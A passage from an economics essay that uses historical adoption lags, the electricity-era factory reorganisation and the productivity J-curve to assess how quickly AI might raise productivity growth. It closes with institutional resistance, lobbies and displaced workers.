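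The method often fails, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single date. For nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, the method put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped these and some imprecise estimates, which left 836. They also assumed that each technology's underlying trend was the same everywhere as in the United States.

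These averages also cover all countries, most of which are not frontier economies. The working version reports how far the American lag differs from the average for each technology, so subtraction gives the lag itself.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, all countries (years) | US lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 57 |
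| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 |

The American lag averages about 21 years across all 15 technologies, less than half the world average. Some of the American lags clearly measure more than the delay before first use. The lag for passenger trains is 57 years, but they were running in the United States by the 1830s, so the country must have been decades behind, on average, in adopting later improvements.

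Comin and Hobijn also find that when one technology is invented ten years after another, the lag between its invention and its arrival in a country is 4.3 years shorter. So technologies invented over ten years arrived in the average country within 5.7 years. As Comin and Hobijn point out, this trend cannot continue forever, because a lag cannot fall below zero.

### How much people use a technology once it arrives

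A country with one power station has adopted electricity but has gained little from it. Comin and Mestieri (2017) therefore separate two measures in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* The adoption lag is how long a technology takes to reach a country, and the intensity of adoption is how much the country then uses it, relative to the size of its economy. On a graph of use over time, a longer lag shifts a country's curve to the right and a lower intensity shifts it down.

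With 25 technologies and 139 countries, they find an average adoption lag of 42 years, and an average intensity of use outside the West of only 47 percent of the Western level. Over two centuries, the lags of rich and poor countries converged, but the gap in intensity widened. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) illustrate this with ships and computers. Indonesia adopted steam and motor ships 131 years after Britain, while Vietnam adopted personal computers only 11 years after the United States. But relative to the size of their economies, Britain used about 2.5 times as much shipping as Indonesia, and the United States used about 5 times as many computers as Vietnam.

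*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization, updates these estimates with mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars. The 31 technologies it covers took an average of 41 years to reach 139 countries. Developing economies use them 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones do. In advanced economies, the trend in arrival time falls from about 39 years for a technology invented in 1820 to about 12 years for one invented in 2000, although individual technologies lie well above or below the trend.

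The newest digital technologies have the shortest lags, with 6 years for the internet, 7 for third-generation (3G) mobile networks and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) ones. These lags are short partly because of how Fink and colleagues date technologies and measure their spread. They date 4G from its first commercial launch in 2009, but electric cars from a prototype that General Motors built in 1973, which gives electric cars a lag of 37 years. Their figures for mobile networks also count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. The estimates are good evidence that digital services now become available quickly, but weaker evidence that people soon use them heavily.

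### From adoption to growth

The speed of adoption can be turned into a growth rate. Let *G* be the natural logarithm of the total rise in output once a technology has spread fully. For a gain of 20 percent, *G* is 0.18, and for a doubling it is 0.69. Let *T* be the number of years adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 percent, and suppose that the gain arrives in step with adoption. On a logistic curve, *b* equals 4.4/T, and adoption rises fastest at the halfway mark, by b/4 a year. This gives

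peak extra growth = 1.1 × G / T

| Years from 10 to 90 percent | Peak extra growth from a 20 percent gain | Peak extra growth from a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 15 | 1.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 7.6 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 15 points |

If a technology spread at the speeds Grübler found and eventually made everyone 20 percent richer, it would add at most 1.3 percentage points to growth. That would be a large effect by historical standards, but smaller than the 2 extra points of a sudden break.

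A doubling over 30 years would add more than 2 percentage points to growth at its peak, but growth would rise to that level gradually. The extra growth would be 0.9 points when 10 percent of users had adopted the technology, 1.5 points five years later and 2.2 points five years after that. If the doubling took 15 years instead, the extra growth would rise from 1.8 to 4.5 points in the five years after adoption reached 10 percent, easily enough for a break.

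Very fast adoption raises growth only briefly. Extra growth stays above half its peak for about 80% of the adoption period, so if adoption takes five years, the boom lasts about four. A lasting jump in the growth rate requires either a very large gain or a succession of gains that arrive faster than before.

The calculation gives all users equal weight. Growth peaks earlier than the formula implies if those with the most to gain adopt first, and later if firms need years to reorganise after adopting.

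### Why many curves add up to steady growth

Economies adopt many technologies over overlapping periods. Suppose a new technology that eventually raises output by 20 percent appears every nine years, producing average growth of 2 percent. If each takes 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, several are always spreading at once, and growth stays so close to 2 percent that no one could tell from the total when any of them arrived. If each takes 15 years, growth still varies by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If each took only five years, growth would swing between 0.6 and 4 percent.

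Technologies differ in size and arrive at irregular intervals, so real growth is less smooth than this. But slow adoption clearly helps explain why electricity, cars and computers changed the long-run growth rate so little.

Faster adoption alone would not raise growth permanently. In the example above, average growth is 2 percent regardless of the speed of adoption, because it depends only on how often new technologies appear and how much each is worth. The same is true in Comin and Hobijn's model. A country with an adoption lag of 20 years is as productive as the frontier was 20 years earlier, and it grows just as fast as long as the lag stays the same. Doubling growth through faster adoption would require the lag to shrink by a year every year. An economy with an eight-year lag could sustain that for at most eight years, and would end up about 17 percent richer than it otherwise would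 have been.

Growth would rise permanently only if inventions arrived faster, and even then the rise would take a long time to show. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer simulated a lasting increase in the rate of invention, meant to represent the Industrial Revolution. Using their estimates of how long countries took to adopt new technologies and how intensively they used them, they found that income took about 120 years to get halfway to its new path, compared with about 14 years in the standard model of capital accumulation. At first nearly all production still relied on older technologies, and newer ones replaced them only gradually. Rich economies in the simulation took about a century to reach 2 percent growth. The adjustment would be faster with the shorter adoption lags of recent digital technologies, so the 120-year figure is not a forecast for AI.

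AI is also likely to spread as a series of applications, each with its own adoption curve, rather than as one product. Suppose AI eventually doubles output through ten equally valuable applications, each of which spreads within five years. If all ten started together, they would add 15 percentage points to annual growth at the peak. If a new one started every two years, they would add about 3.5 points for nearly two decades. Growth would still rise abruptly in that case, but it would be far from explosive.

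### How widely and how heavily people use AI

Figures for AI adoption can be misleading because "using AI" may mean anything from asking a chatbot one question to handing over a whole line of work. Adoption figures for hybrid corn had the same problem. Griliches reports that almost no Iowa farmer planted all of his corn with hybrids in the first year he tried them, and most began with a small part of their land. The share of farmers who had ever used hybrids would therefore have been much higher than the share of corn acreage planted with them, which determined their effect on the harvest.

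Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find a similar gap for AI in the United States. Adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI sales, which are perhaps a better guide to heavy use than the number of users, have grown extremely fast. The companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

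Open models, which anyone can download and run, show that a low price does not guarantee quick adoption. In polling from March 2026, fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who used AI used an open model, and fewer than 6 percent of businesses used the platforms associated with them. Some users may prefer the commercial models. However, open models have gained a lot of ground on services that direct each request to a cheap provider. Carollo and colleagues note that these services' customers tend to be sophisticated and heavy users of AI, and that wider adoption may follow.

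Productivity statistics are consistent with AI spreading slowly. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues judge that most of the improvement came before generative AI could have contributed much.

A small early effect on growth is weak evidence about later effects. Suppose that 20 percent of firms use AI, each for a tenth of the work it could usefully do, so that AI does 2 percent of its potential work. If full use would raise output by 20 percent, and adoption takes 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, AI adds about 0.1 points to growth now, too little to detect. On such a curve, its contribution to growth peaks in 13 years. If adoption takes only five years, the peak comes in a little over four. Both paths look much the same at the start, and a survey that counts any use as adoption would put the economy at 20 percent on the curve instead of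 2 percent.

### What online delivery changes

Some of the old reasons for delay hardly apply to AI delivered over the internet. Companies can release a new model in many countries on the same day. Trying it costs little, so people can find out whether it is useful without waiting for a neighbour's results. Those who pay by the month also have less reason to wait for a better version, because they don't own a machine that loses value when the next one comes out. The lag between invention and first use of such AI may be weeks or months rather than years.

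But much of the delay in earlier cases came after a technology had arrived. Personal computers and the internet each reached the United States within a decade, yet they did not cause a sudden break in growth. As with hybrid corn, a general method may also need local work before it is worth using. A hospital and a law firm can subscribe to the same AI model on the same day, but someone has to make it work with each organization's records, software and standards. If AI systems became good at this work themselves, one of the main reasons for slow adoption would weaken.

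Existing data centres can handle millions of people each asking a chatbot a few questions a day, but using AI for a large part of a country's work would take far more computing power. Delays in building data centres would therefore slow adoption too.

Online delivery therefore removes most of the wait for a technology to arrive, and probably shortens the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of users. It does less to increase how intensively people use the technology, which matters more for output. If full use of AI were worth 20 percent of output, the work done with it would have to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its full level in ten years or less for annual growth to reach even 4 percent at its peak.

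## The further investment that new technologies need

A factory that buys an electric motor, or a law firm that subscribes to an AI model, usually has to change how it works before it gains much. This is especially true of general-purpose technologies, which are used in many industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and Carollo and colleagues, following Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), think AI is also a general-purpose technology. Some of the further investment goes into buildings and equipment. Much of the rest creates intangible capital, such as software, training and redesigned work processes.

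### How factories adapted to electricity

The economic historian Paul David told the best-known story of this kind in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that ran under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and if a shaft broke, every machine on it stopped.

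The first factories to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn the existing shafts, which saved some fuel but left the rest of the factory as it was. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Factories could then be lighter, single-story buildings, with machines arranged in the order that materials passed through them. Managers could also rearrange one part of the factory without stopping the others.

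Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until about 1920. TFP in manufacturing barely grew between 1909 and 1919, then rose by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s. In David's statistical analysis, the growth in electric motors accounts for roughly half of that acceleration. The productivity boom therefore came about 40 years after the power station opened. The San Francisco Fed (2026) counts nearly 100 years because it starts from the discovery of how to generate electric current in the 1830s.

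David gives several reasons for the delay. Old factories still worked, so it rarely paid to knock them down. Power from the grid became cheap only in the 1910s, and architects and engineers needed experience before they could design a good electric factory. Expanding industries, which were putting up new buildings anyway, tended to change first.

The jump in factory productivity growth in the 1920s probably looks larger than it was, because the First World War had disrupted the decade before. Manufacturing was also only about a quarter of the economy, so an extra 5 percentage points of growth there would have added little more than 1 point to growth overall. Still, factory productivity accelerated sharply after decades of very little growth. The gains from a technology can therefore arrive suddenly even when a long period of preparation has delayed them.

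### Taking workers out of production

Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg turned the delay into a formal model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1994). A new general-purpose technology is of no use in their model until someone has developed components that work with it. Its productivity depends on its basic quality λ and on the number of components *n*:

productivity = λ × n^((1 − α)/α)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily one component can replace another, not the capital share. If α is one half, the exponent is 1 and productivity is λ × n. Suppose the old technology has a quality of 1 and 90 components, and the new one has a quality of 1.5. Firms will keep using the old technology until the new one has 60 components, because 1.5 × 60 equals 90.

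If a tenth of all workers leave production to develop those 60 components, output falls by a tenth and stays there until firms switch to the new technology. Each component developed after that raises output, and growth picks up. When new general-purpose technologies keep arriving, the economy repeatedly goes through slow growth followed by fast growth.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt raised two objections to the model in *On the Macroeconomic Effects of Major Technological Change* (1998). First, output in the model falls as soon as the technology arrives, but electricity and computers took decades to have much visible effect of any kind. Second, research and development employs only about 2.5 percent of the workforce, so moving a few more people into it can't reduce output by much. The second objection is weaker if "developing components" includes the hours that managers and ordinary staff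 spend changing how they work, which research budgets don't include.

### Why firms hold on to old methods

Firms also give up useful knowledge when they switch to a new technology. *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, 2007) treats a plant's productivity as depending on the technology built into it and on what its managers and workers have learned about running it. In the model, that knowledge builds up over many years, and much of it is worthless in a plant with a different design.

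Suppose a plant with an old design started at 100 units, and experience has raised its output by 50 percent to 150. A new design is 30 percent better, so a new plant starts at 130. If experience adds 5 percent of its starting output each year, the new plant will overtake the old one only in its fourth year, and the owner has to accept lower output until then. If experience had raised the old plant's output by only 20 percent, to 120, the new plant would produce more from the first day.

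Atkeson and Kehoe used data on how American factories develop with age to set the speed of learning in their model. The model reproduced the slow spread of electricity and the long delay before productivity grew faster, but only when plants began with a large stock of knowledge about the old technology. They therefore doubt that every technological revolution has to be as slow. What this implies for AI depends on how much of firms' knowledge it would make obsolete. An insurer's knowledge of its customers and the law would stay useful, but its routines for passing files between departments might not.

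The French cotton industry provides more direct evidence of firms learning to organise. Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer studied it in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (2024), using records of individual plants from around 1800 and 1840. Before mechanisation, people spun cotton at home. The new machines required mills, and nobody in France had much experience of running one. Owners had to learn how to lay out the building, distribute power, prevent fires and get workers to keep regular hours.

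Juhász and colleagues compared cotton spinning with metalworking and papermaking, which also adopted new technology in this period but had long worked in plants. Around 1800, output per worker varied enormously among cotton mills and was very low at many of them. By 1840 the worst performers had largely disappeared, which accounted for much of the industry's productivity growth. In metalworking and papermaking, productivity rose more evenly across good and bad plants. Cotton mills also closed more often, and the mills that replaced them could copy designs that had worked elsewhere.

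The organisational explanation fits better than competition, which may have forced out the weakest mills but wouldn't explain why cotton had so many more weak mills to begin with. But it applies to AI only if AI needs a comparably new form of organisation. An office that gives its existing staff an AI assistant is more like a paper mill that installed a better machine, and can expect a modest gain fairly soon. A company that wants AI to run whole lines of work, with a few people supervising, is closer to the early cotton mills.

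### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed how this kind of investment distorts the productivity statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose that machines and hours of work stay constant. Let *U* be the stock of intangible capital that statisticians don't measure, and let *N* be the value of the work that goes into adding to it this year. True output is Y + N, because staff who redesign a process are producing something valuable. Official statistics count only *Y*:

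Y = A × F(U) − N

where *F* gives the output that the fixed machines and hours can produce with each amount of intangible capital. Since machines and hours are constant, any growth in *Y* appears in the statistics as TFP growth. As long as *N* is small relative to *Y*, that growth is roughly

measured TFP growth = growth of A + u × growth of U − n × growth of N

where *u* is the output that intangible capital contributes and *n* is unmeasured investment, both as shares of measured output. In the early years *N* rises quickly and *U* is still small, so measured TFP growth is too low. Later *N* levels off or falls while *U* keeps contributing, and measured growth is too high. The level of measured TFP first dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

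In the example below, each unit of intangible capital adds 0.25 units of output a year, starting the year after firms create it, and never wears out. *A* does not change.

| Year | Unmeasured investment | Intangible capital at start of year | True output | Measured output | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 98 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 100.5 | 96.5 | −1.5% |
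| 3 | 4 | 6 | 101.5 | 97.5 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 102.5 | 100.5 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 103 | 103 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 103 | 103 | 0% |

Measured output rises by 5.5 units in years 4 and 5, but 4 of those units appear only because staff have gone back to their ordinary work. Such a rise could easily be mistaken for a lasting increase in the growth rate, although in the example growth is back to zero a year later.

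Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the effect from stock-market values. If investors value a firm at several dollars more for each extra dollar of software it owns, the excess over one dollar may be the value of the training and redesigned processes that go with the software. (This is Tobin's q again, but with the high value explained by hidden assets instead of installation costs.) After adjusting for intangible capital related to computer hardware and software, they found that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. Software accounted for more of the difference than hardware.

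A gap of 15.9 percent, spread over 40 years, would mean that official figures had understated TFP growth by a little under 0.4 percentage points a year. Even that estimate may be too high, because share prices also reflect market power and investors' optimism. Unmeasured investment could plausibly hide a few tenths of a point of annual growth. To hide a sudden increase of 2 points a year for five years, it would have to rise by about 10 percent of GDP, or roughly $3 trillion a year in the United States.

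### What firms have gained from AI so far

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, used Census Bureau data to look for the J-curve in individual manufacturers. At first, firms that adopted AI became less productive than similar firms that did not, by about 1.3 percentage points in the simplest comparison. Productivity fell most at older firms, which is consistent with Atkeson and Kehoe's argument. Early adopters later grew faster than other firms. Most of this AI was software for tasks such as inspection and prediction, from before the current generation of models, so the study is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is today.

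Studies of generative AI tend to find large gains on individual tasks. A February 2026 article in the newspaper Mint cites an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by nearly 40 percent, and a review that found average gains of 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces. But people used generative AI in only 5.7 percent of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. Multiplying that 1.6-point increase by a gain of 15 to 30 percent adds about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. According to Mint, even this estimate is too high, because it assumes that people use all the time they save productively.

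In some jobs, people need much of the time AI saves them to check its results. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, contrasts two studies. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14 percent, with the largest gains among beginners. In the other, a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers working on software they knew well took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Today's models are much better, so the second result may no longer hold. Frey argues more broadly that firms need new arrangements for checking AI's work, such as audit trails and agreed standards of care, and that these take longer to build than new models do.

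In a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and others, nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity from AI, and executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week. Companies surveyed by economists at the American central bank were more positive. They already reported gains, which exceeded 2 percent in finance and highly skilled services, according to *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*, a Czech summary of the survey on Patria.cz. Firms that had not invested in AI in 2025 most often cited outdated company technology, a lack of skilled workers, worries about data misuse and doubts about what AI could do. Further investment is supposed to fix the first two of these problems.

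*AI má jiný investiční cyklus, než předchozí technologie*, a second summary of the same survey, from Patria.cz, reports that typical firms rent AI by subscription and record the cost as a running expense instead of an investment. Additional capital per worker accounts for only about 15 percent of the short-run productivity gain that firms attribute to AI, whereas it was central to the productivity revival of the 1990s. The accounting treatment matters for the J-curve because if employees use a subscription to build a better way of working, neither their time nor the result is recorded as an investment.

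### The American pickup and its possible causes

American productivity growth has improved since the pandemic. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the bureau's averages for the periods before and after late 2019. An earlier bureau release gives the long-run average, Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives the revised figures for 2024 and 2025, and Quartz (2026) gives the figure for the first quarter of 2026.

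| Period | Growth in output per hour (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.1 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to first quarter of 2026 | 2.8 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

The latest productivity figure will probably rise. finanzen.at's *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that on November 25, after the bureau had published that figure, the Commerce Department revised third-quarter GDP growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. If hours worked stay the same, that could add two or three tenths of a point to productivity growth over the year. Even so, U.S. productivity growth has only returned to its long-run average after a weak decade. Growing at 2.2 percent instead of 1.5 percent for nearly seven years has made output per hour almost 5 percent higher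 than it would have been.

Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI was already responsible for part of the improvement. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and said the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". He pointed to strong output alongside a downward revision of about 403,000 jobs. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses introduce AI and so benefits if they believe the gains have begun. He also acknowledged that the data were noisy and that it takes several quarters to confirm a trend.

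Some of his figures have turned out to be too high. He cited economic growth of 3.7 percent for the last quarter of 2025, but the official estimate published later that month was 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. The revised figure for productivity growth in 2025 is 2.3 percent, which is below his estimate but above the 1.9 percent that Mint calculated when it argued that no AI boom was visible.

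Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, trace most of the pickup to causes that came before generative AI, and the timing largely supports them. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, puts the start of the acceleration at the beginning of 2023. ChatGPT had come out only weeks earlier, so hardly any firm could have reorganised around it.

Other changes could have raised output per hour. Tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary employment have removed many workers from less productive jobs, which raises the average without making anyone more productive. Companies may have put off hiring because of uncertainty over tariffs. Spending on data centres has added to output. Frey cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder in good times. By that measure, productivity grew only 0.2 percent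 in the year to the end of 2025.

Some evidence supports Brynjolfsson. Economists at the St. Louis Fed asked workers how much time AI saved them, then compared industries. *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, by the columnist Soumaya Keynes, reports that productivity had accelerated most, relative to its 2015–2019 trend, in the industries where workers saved the most time. But these industries may already have been more innovative. Fortune (2026) reports an earlier St. Louis Fed estimate that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1 percent between 2022 and late 2024. Output per hour grew by 1.6 percent in 2023 and a revised 3.2 percent in 2024, about 1.8 percent more over the two years than it would have grown at the 2007–2019 rate. AI would explain more than half of this excess, but only if workers turned nearly all the time they saved into extra output. Research at the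 Kansas City Fed found that the recent productivity gains were concentrated in a few industries even as AI adoption spread.

The leaders of the Federal Reserve disagree as well. *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the chairman, Kevin Warsh, said in November 2026 that AI could sustain growth well above the long-run average, and that many of his colleagues are less optimistic. Three days later the vice chair, Philip Jefferson, placed the productivity gains "in the future", according to CNA's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*.

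On balance, the Federal Reserve economists have the better case for the pickup as a whole, though AI may have contributed a few tenths of a point a year recently. The J-curve also gives a reason to doubt that the harvest has begun. In the J-curve, measured growth gets its largest boost when unmeasured investment levels off or falls, but the central bank's survey found that firms expected their spending on AI, including training and services, to rise sharply in 2026. If reorganisation is also still increasing, official figures should be understating productivity growth, and the harvest is still to come. Mint concludes that most firms have barely begun to reorganise, which would mean they don't have many gains to harvest yet.

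### What data could settle the question

National productivity figures alone will take years to show whether AI is raising growth. If annual growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, independently from year to year, an eight-year average is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way, which is the difference between 1.5 and 2.2 percent growth. Money and Banking, an economics blog, also judges that the evidence needed to distinguish the main scenarios for AI and growth is years away.

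Data on individual firms could answer the question sooner. Statisticians would need to record how many hours employees spend on training and on redesigning their work, and follow the same firms for several years. If Brynjolfsson is right, firms that did a lot of this work early should have fallen behind similar firms at first and should now be pulling ahead, including in industries unrelated to building data centres. If the pickup has other causes, productivity should have risen about as much in firms that never reorganised. Industry figures would also be more useful if they separated producing AI from using it, but the American national accounts have no separate entry for AI, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

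### Whether AI could do the reorganising

Unlike electric motors, which could not design factories, AI may be able to do some of the work of adapting firms to it. Much of that work is writing software to connect old systems, documenting procedures, preparing training and planning new ways of dividing up tasks. Current models already do a good deal of the programming. If AI halved the cost of the unmeasured investment in the example above, measured output would fall by 1.5 percent at its lowest point instead of 3.5 percent. If firms could also finish all the work in a single year, measured output would fall by 6 percent and then rise by nearly 10 percent the year after. Finishing faster would make measured output swing more, but the lasting gain would still be 3 percent.

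AI would help less with knowledge that firms can get only by trying things out. The early French mill owners could not look up the right layout, because nobody had yet run enough mills to know it. A hospital that lets AI handle referrals similarly has to find out which patients the AI sends to the wrong place, and some of those mistakes take months to appear. Simulations can shorten this trial and error where the process is well understood, as in a warehouse. Some changes also need new buildings or equipment, and others require people to agree on who is responsible when something goes wrong.

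New firms could avoid part of the problem, because they have no old routines to protect and can design their work around AI from the start. They may produce large gains soonest, as new mills did in the cotton industry. But a new insurer or hospital still has to win customers, get licences and hire experienced people, many of whom now work for its established competitors.

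## Laws, organised interests and the movement of workers

A hospital that reorganises around AI still has to obey laws on who may treat patients, and some of its staff may fight the change. Economists have studied several such obstacles: rules that people have based their plans on, groups that block technologies that would make them worse off, and workers who take time to change jobs. Most of these obstacles lower the level of output or delay a gain, though discussions of AI often treat them all as slowing growth.

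Suppose a technology would raise output by 10 percent in an economy that grows by 2 percent a year. If a government bans it permanently, output stays about 9 percent below what it could have been, but still grows by 2 percent a year. If the ban lasts ten years, growth then rises above 2 percent for a while as people adopt the technology, until the loss is gone. A rule that delays every new technology by five years works like a longer adoption lag, leaving the economy five years behind its old path but growing as fast as before. Long-run growth falls only if an obstacle makes improvements smaller or less frequent.

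### Rules that people have built on

The economic historian Douglass North describes institutions as the rules of the game, including informal norms and how people enforce them. Firms, trade unions and political parties are the players. North argues that institutional change is "overwhelmingly incremental", because rules depend on one another and players invest in the skills that existing rules reward. For example, the law requires a doctor's signature on prescriptions, insurers pay for the doctor's time, medical schools train people to prescribe, and courts know whom to hold responsible for a mistake. Allowing AI to sign prescriptions would achieve little unless the other arrangements changed too.

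People who benefit from the existing rules also defend them. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models a contest between an elite and the rest of the population. Political power comes partly from the law and partly from money, organisation or force. An elite that loses legal power can compensate by spending more on lobbying or intimidation. In the simplest version of the model, the extra effort cancels out the reform entirely. In another version, democracy survives but adopts economic policies that favour the elite. One historical example is the American South, where large landowners lost the legal right to own slaves but kept much of their land and their control over poor workers.

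Individual laws may still change often. In *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, Acemoglu and Robinson accept that specific institutions vary a lot within a century, and try to explain why the same people often benefit anyway. For example, a profession that lost its exclusive right to do a task might obtain the exclusive right to supervise the AI that does it.

Institutions that persist in this way mostly lower the level of output, but they could lower long-run growth at the frontier if they discouraged invention. Rigid laws don't always discourage it. Anderlini's *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth* compares laws fixed in advance with laws that courts or governments adapt after seeing the technology. Flexible law produces more innovation when a technology is partly developed and the old rules no longer fit. Fixed law works better at the start, when inventors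 need to trust that the government won't change its mind, and can even lead firms to invest too much in research.

### Groups that stand to lose

Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott's *Monopoly Rights* (1997) presents the best-known model of resistance to technology. In the model, each industry has a coalition of workers or other suppliers that is the only seller of its services to firms using a particular production process. A firm with a better process has to overcome the coalition's resistance before it can enter. The coalition can therefore keep its pay high and its working methods wasteful as long as entry remains unprofitable.

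Earlier studies had found that monopoly reduces an economy's output by a few percent at most. Parente and Prescott calculate that ending this arrangement could roughly triple output without any increase in inputs. This would raise the level of output and not its long-run growth rate, although the transition would look like a growth miracle. If output tripled over 30 years, annual growth would be 3.7 percentage points higher during that period and then return to normal. In *Barriers to Riches*, Parente and Prescott (2002) accordingly predict rapid productivity growth in poor countries that stop protecting established producers.

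The factor of three comes from a model designed to explain why poor countries are poor, so it does not measure how much output any country has lost. It also does not apply to the United States, where most industries already use close to the best available process. But there is good evidence that the behaviour in the model is real. Herrendorf (2004) describes about 1,000 strikes in the Bombay region between the world wars, most of them against changes that would have raised productivity and reduced employment.

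Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tested statistically whether lobbies slow the adoption of new technologies. A simple comparison of countries proves little, because those with good institutions may adopt technologies quickly for many reasons. But lobbying should matter mainly when a new technology threatens an older one. Railway owners have a reason to lobby against lorries, for example, whereas X-ray machines had no established rival. So if lobbies slow adoption, features of government that make it easy to obstruct a newcomer should matter more for lorries than for X-ray machines.

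Comin and Hobijn followed 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries and found this pattern, with large effects, for every relevant feature of government they examined. Some other difference between the two groups of technologies could still explain part of the result, because an old technology that works well gives people a good reason to wait, even without lobbying, and that reason may be stronger in some countries than in others. But the study is much better evidence than a list of famous protests against machines. It measures the speed of adoption, so it shows that lobbies delay gains, not that they lower long-run growth.

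Resistance to a new technology also depends on the size of the market. *Resistance to Technology Adoption* (Desmet and Parente, 2014) models skilled workers who can form a guild to block a technology that doesn't need their skills. Suppose a new machine would save a firm $10 per customer and cost $1 million to install, plus another $2 million if the firm had to defeat a guild. The firm would need 100,000 customers to break even without a guild, and 300,000 with one.

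| Customers | Total saving | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $0.5 million | The machine doesn't pay, so workers need no guild |
| 200,000 | $2 million | The machine would pay, but a guild can block it |
| 400,000 | $4 million | The firm installs the machine despite the guild |

Guilds should therefore appear as markets grow and disappear once markets become large. The timing roughly fits European history, but resistance can last a very long time before guilds disappear. In *The Economics of Guilds*, Ogilvie (2014) dates their heyday to about 1000–1500 and notes that some survived long past 1800. She attributes their survival to conflicts over who gets what, as Acemoglu and Robinson would.

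AI companies sell to a world market, which puts them in the bottom row of the table. But many of the groups they would have to defeat are local. An AI company that wants to take over some of doctors' work may have to persuade regulators separately in each country or American state, and the gain from any one of them may not justify the effort.

### Workers who have to change jobs

Suppose AI takes over all the work of 10 percent of a country's workers at negligible cost. Output does not rise at first, because AI only replaces what those people used to produce. It rises when they find other work, by 10 percent if they are as productive as before, or by 7.5 percent if they are a quarter less productive.

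Faster research also depends on workers moving to new tasks. In *The Great Inflection*, a written debate with Besiroglu about AI and growth, the economist Matt Clancy imagines machines taking over half the tasks needed to invent new technology. In his scenario, inventions arrive faster only if the people who used to do those tasks retrain for the other half.

Studies find that people who lose long-held jobs suffer large and lasting losses in earnings. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms. Years later, they were still earning about 25 percent less than they would have otherwise. Davis and von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), found that American men who lost stable jobs in mass layoffs eventually lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' pay if unemployment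 was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8 percent.

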